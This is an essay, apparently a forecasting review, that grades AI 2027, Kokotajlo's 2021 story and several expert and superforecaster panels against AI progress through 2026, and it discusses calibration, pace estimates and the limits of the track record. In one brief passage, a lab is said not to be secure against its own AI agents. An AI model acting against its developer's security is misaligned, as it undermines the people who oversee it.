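In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast events were moving compared with their own scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June. Its actual valuation was at that level in October, so about two months of predicted growth took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

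They made such an estimate for each quantitative prediction, and the category averages ranged from 58% to 66%. Their headline figure in February 2026 was 65%. In July, a preliminary analysis of newer data raised it to about 75%.

The score depends on the averaging method as much as on those five months of data. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would already have given 75% in February, or 84% using the median, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse indicator. The time horizon result similarly depends on the curve used for comparison. The 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace of the curve on the team's published graph, but that curve contained an error. It was growing at 104% of the pace of a central run of the underlying model.

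The individual results varied widely. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the story had predicted. This objection is serious because the story's later events depend on that speed-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to having overestimated the speed-up at the story's starting point.

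Lifland and colleagues graded the story again in August and estimated that actual progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace. By then they had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so some of the apparent improvement since February may come from removing misses like SWE-bench.

The pace also leaves out errors that aren't about timing. In AI 2027, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen. The leading American company in the scenario is also secure against criminal hacking groups and its own disgruntled employees. Lifland and colleagues doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard, partly because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. They say the scenario's biggest error was in how much the public would care about AI.

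The corrected dates vary with the assumed pace of progress and with other adjustments. In the story, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence ends in December 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 33 months become 51, and the leap ends in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the end to mid-2030. At 75% of the pace, by the August estimate, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

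### Healthy updating or an unstable mainline

The group has also published how its members' median dates for AGI have moved. These figures come from the AI Futures Project, except for the last row, which applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in April.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
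| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecast dates changed sharply again in November 2026. After METR's report on Anthropic, all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

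Revising a forecast can be reasonable, but a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who could would make it now. Lifland's full record has five revisions in a row towards earlier dates between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go in the same direction one time in 16. He says that in 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought people in the field were biased towards them.

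The size of a forecaster's revisions is also evidence of calibration. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the squares of all the revisions to the mean date should add up, on average, to the variance of the original distribution. With a standard deviation of eight years, that total is 64, and a three-year revision accounts for only 9. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for full automation of coding ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so moving the median by a year and a half in April was a small adjustment.

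AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives forecasts three to five years later than the group's old model did. The group attributes the delay more to better modelling than to new evidence. Giving AI less credit for early research speed-ups accounted for about two of the five years at the top of that range. The old model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns, and it also contained a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, modelling the computing power that experiments need added another, and new parameter estimates added the rest.

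Kokotajlo noticed at the time that the new model conflicted with his intuition that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he mostly relied on the model. Three months later, he moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on time horizons. He also cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

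The November evidence was a bigger surprise. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their model's most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If the new forecast is right, the old model, even with its bug, will have come closer to the date of full coding automation than the improved one. With its median settings, the old model gave January 2027, and the improved one gave December 2031.

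A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked whether big changes in the forecast dates would be visible well in advance or could happen with little warning. In November, a single report influenced everyone's forecast more than anything else did.

These revisions are mostly reasonable as changes to broad distributions, though judging by the 4%, the model's distributions seem to have been too narrow in the short run. They are a problem for a dominant mainline, which is supposed to hold under other reasonable assumptions, because this one moved by years when its authors changed their assumptions. Someone who planned around Kokotajlo's expected date would have pushed their plans back by more than two years during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

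### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. That was half of Cotra's median, but ten months remained, and one more doubling would reach 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year.

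That correction may have gone too far. Todd's indirect estimate for the strongest models available in November was 30 to 40 hours, which is inside the January range and well below the new guess. This may be impossible to settle, because METR's main suite can't reliably measure horizons that long. Cotra had foreseen the problem, saying that METR probably couldn't precisely measure a horizon at the 80th percentile.

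Cotra's other forecasts from the same time don't all err in the same direction. When the Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154, Cotra expected it to reach 169 by the end of the year. Lifland and colleagues put it at 161 in August and its growth at 15 points a year, which would bring it to about 167 by the end of the year. Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by December, and expected to be right about roughly four. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems that year.

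### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. That is 33% to 100% of the promised pace, a wider range than AI 2027's.

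| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

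FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. He had placed them about halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, and the faster trend continued. He had also not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

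Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals. If those were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time, so the count is weak evidence about his calibration. It is more informative that both forecasts that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred.

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, 2054 was the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, the median was about 28 years too late. How surprised the researchers should have been depends on the probability they gave to the first two years, which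 can't be worked out from the median alone. Todd's own forecast is easier to score because he gave a probability of 7% by December 2027. If the solution is correct, his Brier score would be 0.86.

A forecast with a distant deadline can score well even if it misjudges the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. With a correct solution in September 2026, 14 years before the deadline, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

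In spring 2026, the same panel again forecast slower progress than occurred. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, far above the median forecast.

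Todd's "almost everyone" has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified (forecast 88%, result 81%) and too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%). They were not typical, since most had come through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

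Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate than most individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm either. This supports extrapolation as a starting point, although it did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

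### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is the longest test of a written path so far. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected chatbots to start writing "notes to self" before answering, which resembles what developers later called chain-of-thought reasoning, and then to work in groups that check one another's output. His estimate that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026 was too low. He made his predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be for each new technology, and he says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

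Some of his technical predictions were wrong too. He expected new chip factories to open faster than they did. He also thought companies would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The agents arrived roughly when he expected, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research problems instead.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly held up, while his political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The internet did not split into separate networks for rival ideologies, and AI did not change political opinions as he had feared. Nardo finds the same pattern in AI 2027, citing its prediction that Chinese laboratories would merge. Nardo argues that extending a line on a logarithmic chart can predict capabilities, but not how voters will react to an accident or whether the United States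 and China will negotiate. Nardo expects such questions to matter more and more to how AI develops.

Other records partly support this. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Cotra made the same kind of mistake. However, Kokotajlo predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China, though he dated them almost two years too late, and his error about chip factories had little to do with politics. Political claims are also vaguer, which makes them harder to grade. Kokotajlo thinks AI propaganda may be as widespread as he predicted and nobody has noticed.

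Nardo also points out that AI 2027 gave broad distributions, whereas the 2021 story gave a single guess, even though AI 2027 had a larger team and looked only two years ahead. Nardo takes this as a sign that forecasting is getting harder, but it could equally mean that the forecasters have become better at stating their doubts.

### How far to trust the record

Successful forecasters are easier to find than unsuccessful ones. If 100 people had written detailed stories in 2021, and each had a 3% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. AI 2027 is a better test because he was already well known when it came out, and people would have noticed if it had failed. Progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace is a good result for a story that many readers took for science fiction. Panels and tournaments avoid the selection problem altogether because they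 enrol people before anyone knows the answers, and on AI those people mostly did worse.

Most of the successes also depend on one fact, which is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. If n forecasts all have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty successful forecasts about benchmarks, time horizons and revenue are worth about two. Someone who simply guessed high on every question would have looked perceptive on nearly all of them, and would look equally foolish on all of them if the trend broke.

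The record is also short. Most of these forecasts looked one or two years ahead, and none of the group's dates for an Automated Coder or anything beyond it has been tested yet. Accuracy over a year or two seems to be a poor guide to longer forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

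Some forecasts may be hard to score when their dates arrive. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that the probability the company assigns to this is unclear. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if a government or company does, a missed date won't count against the forecasts.

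The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
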